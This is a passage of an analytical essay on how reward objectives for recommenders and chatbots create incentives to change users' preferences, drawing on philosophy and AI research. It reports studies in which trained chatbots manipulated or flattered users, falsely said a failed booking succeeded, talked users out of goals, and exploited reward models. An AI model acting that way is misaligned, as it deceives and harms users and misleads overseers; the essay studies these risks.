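The first influence action earns 0 from A and turns the person into B. The second earns 20 from B, who would have preferred inaction, and keeps the person as B for another step. At the last step, keeping B can't earn any later reward, so the system does what B wants and earns 25. Both selves rate the plan 10 points below permanent inaction, but no other plan earns as much real-time reward.

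The effect comes entirely from how high B's scores are. If we subtract 20 from each, B scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, as A does. B still prefers inaction by the same 5 points, but the plan's real-time total drops from 45 to 5, and the system now leaves the person alone.

In an ordinary MDP with a fixed horizon, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. Under real-time reward, a constant added to one self's scores acts as a bonus for every step at which that self is present. A user who started rating everything higher, without wanting anything different, would create the same incentive.

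A utilitarian could still defend the verdict by arguing that B may be much happier than A, so the system does the person a service by turning A into B. Carroll and colleagues raise this question and side with the person's autonomy. They argue that if both selves reject the influence, the system should not overrule them by weighing their satisfaction for them. The utilitarian might reply that neither self could say it would rather be B, because the model's reward functions cannot score a change of cognitive state directly. In this example, however, the influence action always produces B, so either self could have shown it was glad of the change by giving that action a high score, but neither does.

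The defence also assumes that satisfaction at different times can be added up, and that A and B score on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues compare objectives that add satisfaction across times, but they take no position on whether A and B share a scale.

### Counting only frustrated preferences

Bob's feed gains by creating a preference and then satisfying it. One reply is that this is no gain. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended a view of this kind, called antifrustrationism, in the 1990s. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference.

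Carroll and colleagues do not test this reply, but a calculation of our own can use their numbers for Bob. It replaces each score with its shortfall, which is how far the score falls below the highest one the same self could have given at that step. Natural Bob's highest score is 10, for inaction, so content falls 110 short. Influenced Bob's highest score is 100, for content, so inaction falls 200 short. Each Bob still judges only his own steps, and the system now tries to minimise the total shortfall.

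| Bob at the start | Always inaction | Always conspiracy content | Smaller shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0 | 110 | Inaction |
| Influenced | 200 | 0 | Conspiracy content |

These totals do not grow with the horizon, because after the first step Bob always gets what his current self wants. A natural Bob is therefore safe from the feed however far ahead the system plans. The new rule also handles the case in which real-time reward led the system to act against the wishes of both selves. Inaction has a shortfall of 0 for both A and B, and influence has a shortfall of 5 for each, so permanent inaction scores 0 and the three-step plan scores 10.

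But the rule favours whichever self is already there. It keeps Bob as he is, natural or influenced, however he came to be that way. If another company's feed made him a conspiracy theorist last week, a system that counts only shortfalls will keep him one. This holds whatever the particular numbers are, because in a world like Bob's, where only his state of mind varies, the system can always bring the total shortfall to zero by giving the present self what it wants at every step. Myopic reward recommends the same thing.

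A defender could measure frustration against what the person wants, even when the system cannot provide it. This would be dangerous for someone like Alice. Suppose her assistant loses 10 points at every step because her wish to eat well goes unmet whatever it does, and would lose 30 points once for talking her out of the wish. Over ten steps it would lose 100 points if she kept the wish, so it scores better by talking her out of it. The system no longer gains anything by creating preferences, but it now gains by removing them, and it would get a perfect score for a person with no preferences.

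### Systems trained on immediate approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a therapy-style chat, the simulated users wanted encouragement for things such as drug use or violence, and they gave good ratings if they got it. At first the chatbot almost always responded appropriately, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage them.

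The chatbot learned this even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward such encouragement. It identified those users from clues in their background and treated everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little difference.

These therapy chats lasted a single turn, so changing a user could not earn the chatbot any later reward. It learned to please users as they already were. Another setting is closer to Bob's. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice, decided whether to go ahead, and then rated the rest of the conversation. Those who went ahead had a good experience and could give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

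In a third setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of making the booking. It tried to change what users wanted because it could not provide it, much as Alice's assistant would if it counted only frustrations.

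These experiments don't test Theorem 1, which concerns long horizons, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce clearly more harmful behaviour. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and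 began to withdraw it three days later.

The episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the shift toward flattery larger.

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible remedy if people tire of flattery, as the influenced self did in the example where enjoyment faded. But if flattery turns users into people who go on enjoying it, rewarding long-term satisfaction gives the system more reason to flatter them. The company's two accounts contain no evidence about which is more common.

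The most direct recent evidence on approval and regret is still Sharma and colleagues' finding that users rated potentially distorting conversations above average. They also tested a preference model, a reward model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the reply with more potential for distortion higher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may be the cause, but they also allow that many people may want to defer to an assistant. If so, users would not later see their high ratings as a mistake.

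Regret would help distinguish these explanations, but it rarely appears in the data. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as expressions of regret, in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. The researchers think both figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

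## Final reward: judging by the person who comes out at the end

Alice's assistant soothed her worries about her health instead of refusing her unhealthy orders, and she now eats badly and feels fine about it. Real-time reward would count her contentment only for the meals she eats without worrying. Under final reward, the contented Alice also scores everything that came before, and she thinks the assistant did well even on the evenings when she was still anxious and it persuaded her not to worry.

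There is a good case for letting the person at the end judge. Carroll and colleagues motivate this objective by saying that people generally refine what they want over time, so a judgment made afterwards should be the best one available. A patient knows better whether an operation was worthwhile a year later than on the day. People can also see through some tricks in hindsight that worked on them in the moment. In one of the paper's examples, users enjoy clickbait until it makes them distrust their feed. They then give clickbait low scores, so a system that maximises final reward shows ordinary news.

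Chatbot developers often collect roughly this kind of judgment. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read finished replies and say which they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, though they also list it under myopic reward. A reply can influence its readers before they judge it, so training can reward replies that flatter, sound authoritative or hide information.

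### The system picks its own judge

The argument from hindsight leaves out what made the later self differ from the earlier one. This matters in Bob's case even if the system acts only once.

| The system's one action | Bob afterwards | His score for that action |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Natural | 10 |
| Conspiracy content | Influenced | 100 |

Real-time reward favoured the content only at horizons of three steps or more, but final reward favours it even at a horizon of one. The Bob who scores the item is the Bob it has just produced, so natural Bob's score of −100 doesn't count, and the system would still show the item if he scored it at minus a million. Over H steps, permanent influence earns 100H and permanent inaction earns 10H, so shortening the horizon does not remove the incentive to influence Bob. Carroll and colleagues call this a carte blanche for influence.

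Final reward fits the middle reading as well as initial reward does, since one self judges everything. But the system can choose the last self, which it can't do with the first because that self already existed when the system began.

The assistant can even choose at the last step which Derek will judge all the others. Suppose that Derek, the reluctant poet, scores encouragement as before, and that one step without it is enough to bring back his old ambition. The best plan under final reward is to encourage him for nine steps and leave him alone at the tenth. Derek ends up as a dreamer again and gives the nine steps a total of 90. His scores at the time add up to −70, because he hated eight of the nine. If the assistant had encouraged him at the tenth step as well, an unhappy poet would have judged all ten steps, for a total of −100.

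A defender could object that the real Derek would remember those years and no longer dream of poetry. He might, and then this plan would fail. But that objection depends on Derek's memory, and final reward gives authority to the person at the end whether or not that person has learned anything.

The influence can look harmless. Carroll and colleagues also describe a person and a robot cooking together in a version of the video game Overcooked. At first the person enjoys only carrying plates, but doing any task makes them like it more. Each dish is worth 25 points and needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who had come to care only about onions could get 28 points from a dish, while one who cares only about plates could get 26. Both real-time and final reward give the robot a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and comes to like onions.

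### "I'll be glad I did it"

People use a version of final reward in their own decisions. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she would be glad of it the next day. This looks sensible. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad she did it, but few people would call this a good reason to conceive at fourteen.

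Harman sets aside cases in which the gladness is faulty, such as a drug that ruins someone's life while making them pleased to have taken it. The young mother, by contrast, may know that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains this child.

Someone who defends the girl's reasoning needs a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects to have it later, expects it to be reasonable then, and does not expect to be a worse judge by then. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because the truth about a matter stays the same and a later self who knows at least as much can serve as an expert on it. But Harman argues that what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because we can come to love different people. The mother's preference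 is reasonable because of her love. The girl does not yet have that love, so she can't justify having the preference now by expecting to have it later.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a different child. Her later gladness therefore supports both options. Harman rejects even the weaker conclusion that both are reasonable. She argues that the girl's life would go so much better if she waited that conceiving now would be unreasonable, however glad she would later be.

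Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, puts the reasoning into symbols. Let w<sub>a</sub> be the world that results from choosing option a, and U<sub>a</sub> the utility function the person will later have if they choose it, with w<sub>b</sub> and U<sub>b</sub> defined in the same way for option b. To say that the person will be glad they chose a is to say that

$$U_a(w_a) > U_a(w_b)$$

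Pettigrew finds two faults in treating this as a reason to choose a, one of which is that it ignores what the person wants now. His example is Deborah, who has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She would love either child so much that she would prefer that child to any other, and Pettigrew supposes that she would be equally satisfied either way. Her later preferences therefore cannot settle whether she should wait, but her present preference for waiting can.

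The inequality also compares the wrong things. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a bleak book and a frothy one. The bleak book would leave him in such low spirits that he would rate having read it low and having read the frothy one even lower, so he would technically be glad of his choice. The frothy book would leave him cheerful and highly satisfied with it. If he has no preference now, he should compare how satisfied he would be with each book after reading it, U<sub>a</sub>(w<sub>a</sub>) and U<sub>b</sub>(w<sub>b</sub>), and so choose the frothy one.

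Final reward already makes this second comparison. Both of Bob's possible final selves would be glad of what the system did, and final reward breaks the tie by comparing 100 with 10. But it still has the other fault, since natural Bob's present wishes don't count if the system influences him. In Deborah's case, final reward would rank the two pregnancies equally.

One of Pettigrew's examples helps the defender of final reward. A cafeteria offers two menus, each starting with a pill. The first menu's pill makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then the diner gets lemon sorbet. The second menu's pill makes the diner hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then the diner gets chocolate ice cream. The diner will prefer chocolate either way, but Pettigrew thinks they should obviously choose the first menu and enjoy the sorbet. Here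 it seems right to pick the future self who will be better satisfied. But unlike natural Bob, who strongly objects to what would change him, the diner doesn't object to becoming either person.

Pettigrew thinks the everyday reasoning is always mistaken, even about whether to go for a run, because it needs further premises about present wishes and about how satisfied each later self would be. Harman thinks it is usually good, because being glad of a choice is usually a sign that the choice was best. On her view, gladness loses its value as evidence when the choice would have produced it whether or not the choice was best.

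### Nudges and broken legs

Governments and parents, like an assistant, choose on other people's behalf, and both have tried to justify their choices by later approval. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any option, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would judge themselves better off as a result. Pettigrew (2022) spells out this "as judged by themselves" test in *Nudging for changing selves*. The judgment that counts is the one people would make after the nudge if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational biases.

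Sunstein himself, writing with the philosopher L. A. Paul, later raised a problem for the test. In Pettigrew's version of it, a government nudges someone who prefers to stay childless into adopting a child. The new parent comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. But the government has led this person to a goal they did not have beforehand and acquired only because of the nudge. Pettigrew points out that the test applies Harman's reasoning to another person. The obvious fix is to ask people beforehand as well.

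The ideal conditions do not help, because the new parent has made no mistake for them to correct. For the same reason, interviewing users more carefully, with all the facts in front of them, would not fully fix final reward. It would expose lies and hidden information, but it would not undo a change in what someone cares about.

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) discusses what parents may do to a child on the grounds that "you'll be glad I did it". In one example, an old clown of the Fratellini family gratefully told a television audience that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father foresaw this gratitude, it hardly excused him. Howard also considers a case from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief, and the patient later endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls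 held that this endorsement does nothing to justify the treatment. If asked why the patient will be glad, the psychiatrist can only cite the treatment as the cause, without giving a justification.

But Howard thinks Rawls goes too far. All our values have causes, and parents influence their children's values all the time without asking. A child who hated piano lessons may grow up to value music, and can then give reasons for being glad of the lessons. Howard proposes considering how the child would feel in every relevant future, including the one where the parents acted differently.

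Howard and Harman also disagree about a case where people dispute which future is better. Hearing parents decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to love the deaf adult he becomes and to be glad of their choice. Harman thinks they choose wrongly, because she thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard doubts this and thinks the parents may well be right to decline the implant, but that their argument is bad. Parents who chose the implant could use the same argument, and it would be just as bad.

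### Learning and adapting

Hindsight deserves weight when the later self has learned something. Suppose Alice stopped worrying because a doctor examined her and explained that her diet was doing her no harm. Her approval would then be some evidence about whether the assistant was right to order the burgers. If she stopped worrying only because the assistant was good at calming her, her approval is evidence only that it succeeded in calming her. We can roughly tell these cases apart by asking whether the earlier Alice would have changed her mind if someone had told her what the later Alice knows. The doctor's findings would probably have persuaded her, but she would probably have been horrified to hear how calm she was going to be.

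The test works less well for things that people learn only by experience. As Howard notes, parents may know the joy of reading music when their child cannot yet imagine it. Testimony from others who have been through the same change can help, though the change has already affected them too. Experience can also teach someone a great deal without making their verdict on the original choice authoritative. Harman's young mother has learned what it is like to love her child, but this doesn't show that fourteen was a good age to have one.

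Even a real lesson may not justify what the assistant did. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money and still think the gamble was wrong. A final rating can easily reflect this kind of happiness without the criticism.

Final reward alone does not capture any of these distinctions. It scores each step with the last self's reward function, regardless of how that self came to judge that way, so the informed Alice and the soothed Alice could give exactly the same scores.

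### Constructive Alignment and its last judge

Kanwal and Tran's framework in *Constructive Alignment* can represent more of this difference. It separates a person's beliefs from their preferences and divides the preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to increase the person's well-being over the whole trajectory τ. It has to estimate that well-being from behaviour, feedback and language, and it may use only policies that satisfy constraints on how it changes people.

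Kanwal and Tran object to methods that rely on the preferences people express during an interaction. These methods privilege earlier or momentary states, they argue, although people may later regret what satisfied them at the time. Their answer is a constraint called reflective endorsement:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here θ<sub>T</sub> is the person's preference state at the last step, T. D<sub>refl</sub> measures how dissatisfied the person in that state is with what happened, and ε<sub>refl</sub> is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if that person would prefer some readily available revision of the trajectory.

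This makes the final self the judge again. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the constraint is "horizon-relative" and say they fixed a single moment of evaluation for simplicity. One could instead require endorsement over a period, or give later regrets less weight. Derek's case shows how much can depend on the date. If T falls after his ninth step of encouragement, he is a poet who would undo all nine, but one step later he is a dreamer whose only complaint is that the encouragement stopped.

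A constraint is still safer than an objective. Final reward increases with the judge's delight, while reflective endorsement requires only that the judge have no serious complaints. Reflective endorsement closely resembles Pettigrew's inequality and has the same weakness, since natural Bob would endorse permanent inaction and influenced Bob would endorse permanent content. The choice between them then depends on the estimate of well-being. If that estimate relies on Bob's own feedback, influenced Bob's enthusiasm could easily tip it towards the content.

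The other constraints have to make up for this. The most direct is bounded influence, which compares the person's preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π<sub>0</sub>:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The function d measures the distance between the two average preference states at step t. This distance may not exceed a limit δ<sub>max</sub> at any step, and its sum over all steps may not exceed a budget B. If we write natural Bob as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, and take inaction as the baseline, permanent content produces a distance of 1 after the first item, so any δ<sub>max</sub> below 1 forbids it. The constraint addresses the main flaw of final reward by limiting which final selves the system can produce.

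But the formula compares averages. If a system showed permanent content to three Bobs in ten, chosen at random, and left the others alone, the gap would be only 0.3. The system would pass a limit of 0.5 even though it had completely changed those three.

The constraint also adds the standpoint of the person under the baseline policy, and somebody has to choose that baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's current course involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because protecting the person's agency may then require changing that course.

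Another constraint, epistemic integrity, requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. It would probably stop Bob's feed, which presumably teaches him falsehoods. It would also stop an assistant that calmed Alice by telling her that fast food was good for her heart. It would not stop an assistant that told her the truth and gradually led her to care less about a long life, because Kanwal and Tran restrict the constraint to factual error.

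Inner coherence, which limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, could make matters worse for Alice. Her craving for burgers conflicts with her commitment to her health. Kanwal and Tran hope systems will help people align their immediate choices with their deeper commitments. But their formula measures only how much the layers conflict, and the conflict also disappears if Alice gives up her commitment. The rule that counted only frustrated preferences had the same problem.

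The last requirement, for which they give no formula, is that a system should keep people's options open when their preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict. This would protect Alice while she is still torn, but once the assistant has soothed her, her preferences look clear and settled, so the requirement constrains the assistant much less.

A truthful assistant might therefore satisfy every constraint and still talk Alice out of her resolution, if it changed her slowly enough to stay within the influence budget. Whether this is allowed depends on B, δ<sub>max</sub> and the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave all three open, as normative decisions that designers should make explicitly.

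## Myopic reward: clickbait and the self of the moment

Kanwal and Tran would let a system plan far ahead but limit how much it may change people along the way. A more drastic remedy is to stop it planning ahead by using myopic reward, which counts only the next step. The system then gains nothing by changing a person to earn later rewards. Carroll and colleagues add that a system trained one step at a time cannot learn a form of influence that takes several steps.

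Myopia also seems gentler than a rule against changing people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having no incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change people's minds. A system built to preserve preferences would have a reason to keep such arguments from people.

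### The clickbait feed

In the clickbait case, users enjoy misleading headlines until they stop trusting their feed, and a one-step system misses this loss of trust. Suppose a user who trusts her feed scores clickbait at 8 and ordinary news at 5. After a single piece of clickbait, she permanently loses that trust and scores clickbait at −5 and news at 1. The table compares three systems over ten steps.

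| Objective | What the system shows | Total of her scores at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Clickbait once, then news | 17 |
| Real-time reward | News nine times, then clickbait | 53 |
| Initial reward | Clickbait ten times | −37 |

The myopic system compares 8 with 5 and shows the clickbait. Her disillusionment is a side effect that the system gains nothing from but has no reason to avoid. The system that plans all ten steps holds the clickbait back until the last step, when there is no later reward to lose. A system that planned only two steps ahead, and planned again after each step, would never show the clickbait, because it would always plan to show news now and clickbait next.

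Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in this case, because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Relative to that baseline, myopic reward creates an influence incentive at the shortest possible horizon.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the change worked. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to learn to make users addicted. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the choice that earns more changes with each step added to the horizon. Influence earns 1 at every step, while inaction earns, for example, 0.5 at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence has the higher total over any odd number of steps, and inaction over any even number, so neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon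 is reliably safe.

### Full authority for one step

A myopic system treats Bob according to his current state. It leaves natural Bob alone and shows influenced Bob conspiracy content at every step. If he has a 1% chance at each step of losing interest on his own while watching, he stays influenced for 100 steps on average. Once he loses interest, the myopic system stops showing him the content, whereas a system optimising his initial reward would draw him back in if that reward was recorded while he was influenced.

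The self of the moment therefore has full authority over the next step, and later selves have none, even though they have to live with the result. The disillusioned reader, for example, had no say in whether she was shown the headline. But the present self has no authority over later steps either. When Alice tells her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, it has no request to refuse yet. When she later orders a burger, only her wish for it at that moment counts, so a myopic assistant could keep a promise to her only if she still wanted it kept.

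### Myopia that is only apparent

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sightedness as a safety measure, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. A developer can reward a system one step at a time and still get one that acts as if it were planning much further ahead. Carroll and colleagues show how this can happen in a recommender.

In 2016, by their account, YouTube chose videos to maximise how long users would watch in a session. A program can do this by choosing each video without planning the ones after it. But the length of the session also depends on those later videos, which the same program chooses.

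Such a recommender has two parts. A predictor, Q̂(s, a), estimates the long-term metric if the system shows item a to a user in situation s. The policy then shows the item with the highest estimate:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

The company runs this policy, records what users do, retrains the predictor on the records and runs the new version. This cycle is called policy iteration in reinforcement learning. Retraining estimates how much reward each action leads to if the current policy makes all the later choices. Picking the action with the highest estimate improves the policy, because a policy that chooses at least as well at every step, judged by those estimates, does at least as well overall. If the estimates are accurate enough, repeated rounds lead to the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose.

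Two rounds are enough in Bob's case. Suppose the metric is the sum of the scores Bob gives in the moment over a ten-step session, and the first version of the system tosses a coin at each step. The table shows what a perfect predictor would learn about the first step with natural Bob.

| Version that produced the data | Total after inaction | Total after conspiracy content | Next version's choice |
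|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | −215 | −280 | Inaction |
| Gives each Bob what he wants now | 100 | 800 | Conspiracy content |

Under the coin toss, the immediate loss from showing natural Bob content is larger than the later gain, so the second version shows him none. It does show content to influenced Bob, and so behaves exactly like a myopic system. But with this behaviour, a natural Bob who sees one item then receives nine more that he enjoys. Once the predictor has learned this, the third version shows him the first item, even though no version ever plans more than one action.

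The second row of the table holds only if somebody has shown content to a natural Bob, and the second version never does. Unless the company also runs some random experiments, its new records contain nothing about that choice, and the third version may never learn to make it. Carroll and colleagues also note that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and their surroundings change between rounds, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their results for variety. Nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect in practice.

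Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, turn the same argument into a deliberate method for training chatbots. A company deploys a chatbot, records whole conversations and their outcomes, and trains a predictor of the outcome each possible reply leads to. It then uses a standard method for improving single replies, with this predictor as the reward model. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy that improves each reply by this measure also improves the expected outcome of the whole conversation. In six simulated negotiation settings, their method outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn alternatives. They too warn that a chatbot that always replies the same way produces data about very few replies, and they suggest randomly varying the tone and length of its replies.

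Krueger and colleagues had raised the general worry in 2020. They call an incentive hidden if a system does not learn a behaviour that would improve its performance. In one of their tests, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step, so a learner that counts only the present reward should never cooperate. Ordinary learners passed the test. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, cooperation often took over, although each learner still counted only its present reward.

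Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection, using Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action. Although it was set to ignore future rewards, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, so it credited the present move with the benefit of the previous one.

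In a toy simulation of a news recommender, selection among learners made users' interests drift faster and further. The simulation had some drift built in, so the result shows that selection can increase drift, but not how much drift real feeds cause. The researchers tried to prevent this effect by repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from having given up reward earlier. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

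Chatbots can go through an outer loop of this kind without anyone designing it. Users post outputs they like on the web, and developers train the next model on web text. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that fine-tuning on selected outputs is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each output that passes the selection and 0 for the rest. In their experiments, the fifth generation of a small model solved more than twice as many planning puzzles as the original. A program checked the solutions, so the selection didn't depend on anyone's preferences. On the web, it would depend on what users prefer at the moment they post.

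### One training run, two descriptions

How to divide time into steps has seemed obvious so far, because Bob's feed shows one item at a time. It is much less obvious for a chatbot, which writes its replies in tokens (words or parts of words).

Carroll and colleagues classify standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare finished replies, in two ways, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is a token, a reply of 300 tokens has 300 steps, and the reader judges all of them after reaching the end, which resembles final reward. If a step is a turn in the conversation, the reply is a single action and nothing after it counts, which resembles myopic reward. The data, the training program and the finished model are the same in both descriptions. Carroll and colleagues concede that the first description is somewhat strained, because it requires treating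 every token as a chance to influence the reader and assuming that raters start each reply in the same frame of mind.

The same thing happens with other ways of collecting ratings. In the table below, the entries for turns and the first entry for tokens come from Carroll and colleagues. The other entries follow by the same reasoning.

| What the training rewards | A step is a token | A step is a turn | A step is a conversation |
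|---|---|---|---|
| A rating of one reply | Final reward | Myopic reward | Covers only part of a step |
| One rating of the whole conversation | Final reward | Final reward | Myopic reward |
| The sum of ratings given after each reply | A different judge for each reply's tokens | Real-time reward | Several judges within one step |

The same training favours the last self in one column and the present self in another because "last" and "present" are positions in a sequence, which change when the sequence is divided differently. But in both descriptions of RLHF, the rater is someone who has just finished reading the reply, so "privileges a self" describes more than how somebody chose to draw the steps.

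The timing of the evaluation matters more than the choice between the two labels. Myopic reward, as defined earlier, uses the person's evaluation from before the action, while final reward over a single step uses their evaluation from after it. The two evaluations can be opposite, as they are for Bob's first conspiracy item. Someone who rates a reply after reading it gives the second kind. Calling RLHF myopic therefore makes it sound safer than it is, because a flattering reply can win the reader over before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the turn-level description should use the reader's evaluation from before the reply or after it.

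The number of selves the objective passes over does depend on how we describe the steps. The reader halfway through a reply is a separate self if steps are tokens, but doesn't appear at all if steps are turns. So the middle reading, on which each objective gives authority to one standpoint, is incomplete until we specify the length of a step. We can avoid this problem by asking when each judgment was made and which of the system's actions it rewards, because these are facts about the training that stay the same however we count the steps.

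### How developers train chatbots now

All three arrangements in the table appear in recent work. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a move from training on single replies towards training on whole conversations. Training on single replies is still common. OpenAI, in an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says it updated GPT-4o by giving the model a prompt, asking it to write responses and rewarding it with signals from several sources. *MUSIC* (2025) reports that widely used human preference datasets mostly compare single turns or conversations that differ only in the last turn, so even a rating of a long conversation may amount to a judgment on one reply.

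Some newer methods judge the conversation as a whole. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns from preferences between entire conversations and does better than ordinary RLHF at tasks such as tutoring. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) gives each conversation one reward at the end. Both methods are close to final reward if each turn counts as a step. A test in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) illustrates why developers want this. In five-turn conversations with simulated users, individually acceptable replies harmed the conversation as a whole, much as clickbait did.

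*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) covers the third arrangement, in which a reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far and training maximises the average score. The chatbot still learned to exploit the reward model, using some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as stacking up questions. This set-up would be real-time reward if the user rated each reply live, but with a reward model the classification depends on what the model has learned. Its scores may approximate the user's present judgment if they reflect changes in the user that show up in the conversation, but the set-up is closer to initial reward if the model applies the standards of people who gave their ratings months earlier.

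Some rewards record no evaluation. Jiang and colleagues, for example, suggest tracking the number of purchases. A purchase shows what the customer wanted when buying, and a system trained only on purchases would ignore the customer's regret a week later.

Developers also choose which trained model to release. OpenAI tests promising versions on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and their patterns of use. Patterns of use can reflect much more than one turn, because they may show whether people come back. So a company that trains a chatbot one reply at a time may still select it for its longer-term effects on users, as Krueger and colleagues did with their populations of learners. The company's selection is probably much weaker than theirs, because there are few candidates and people make the final decision.

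## Counterfactual reward: the self who never met the system

Myopic reward is meant to remove the system's motive for influencing the person by ignoring everything after the next step. Counterfactual reward can include as many future steps as the designer likes, but it prevents the system from choosing who judges them. Each step is judged by the person as they would have been by then if the system had done nothing.

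Like initial reward, counterfactual reward uses preferences that the system's actions cannot alter, but it also allows for personal growth. Charlie, the therapy patient, endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when developers recorded his preferences. If he would have come to question those patterns after a year without the chatbot, then from that point on the chatbot has to satisfy the preferences of a Charlie who questions them.

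### The formula, term by term

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The first factor, P(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ | π<sub>noop</sub>), is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t if the system always did nothing. The second, R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>), is the score that a person in that state gives to what the system did at that step. The inner sum weights the scores by those probabilities. It therefore evaluates the system's actual behaviour by the standards the person might have had if the system had stayed idle. The probabilities do not depend on the system's policy, so the system cannot change them.

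Suppose Bob is already influenced when the system starts. Left alone, he would become natural after one step, so influenced Bob judges the first step and natural Bob judges the other nine.

| What the system does | Counterfactual reward | Total of Bob's scores at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction throughout | −10 | −10 |
| Conspiracy content once, then inaction | 190 | 80 |
| Conspiracy content throughout | −800 | 1,000 |

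The best plan under counterfactual reward is to show Bob one item and then stop, which earns 100 for the first step and 10 for each of the other nine. Optimising initial reward would have kept him influenced for all ten steps. The single item still keeps him influenced for one step longer than he would have been without the system, so counterfactual reward also creates an influence incentive. At the second step, the formula scores inaction at +10, as natural Bob would, although the Bob who is present still wants content and would score it at −100.

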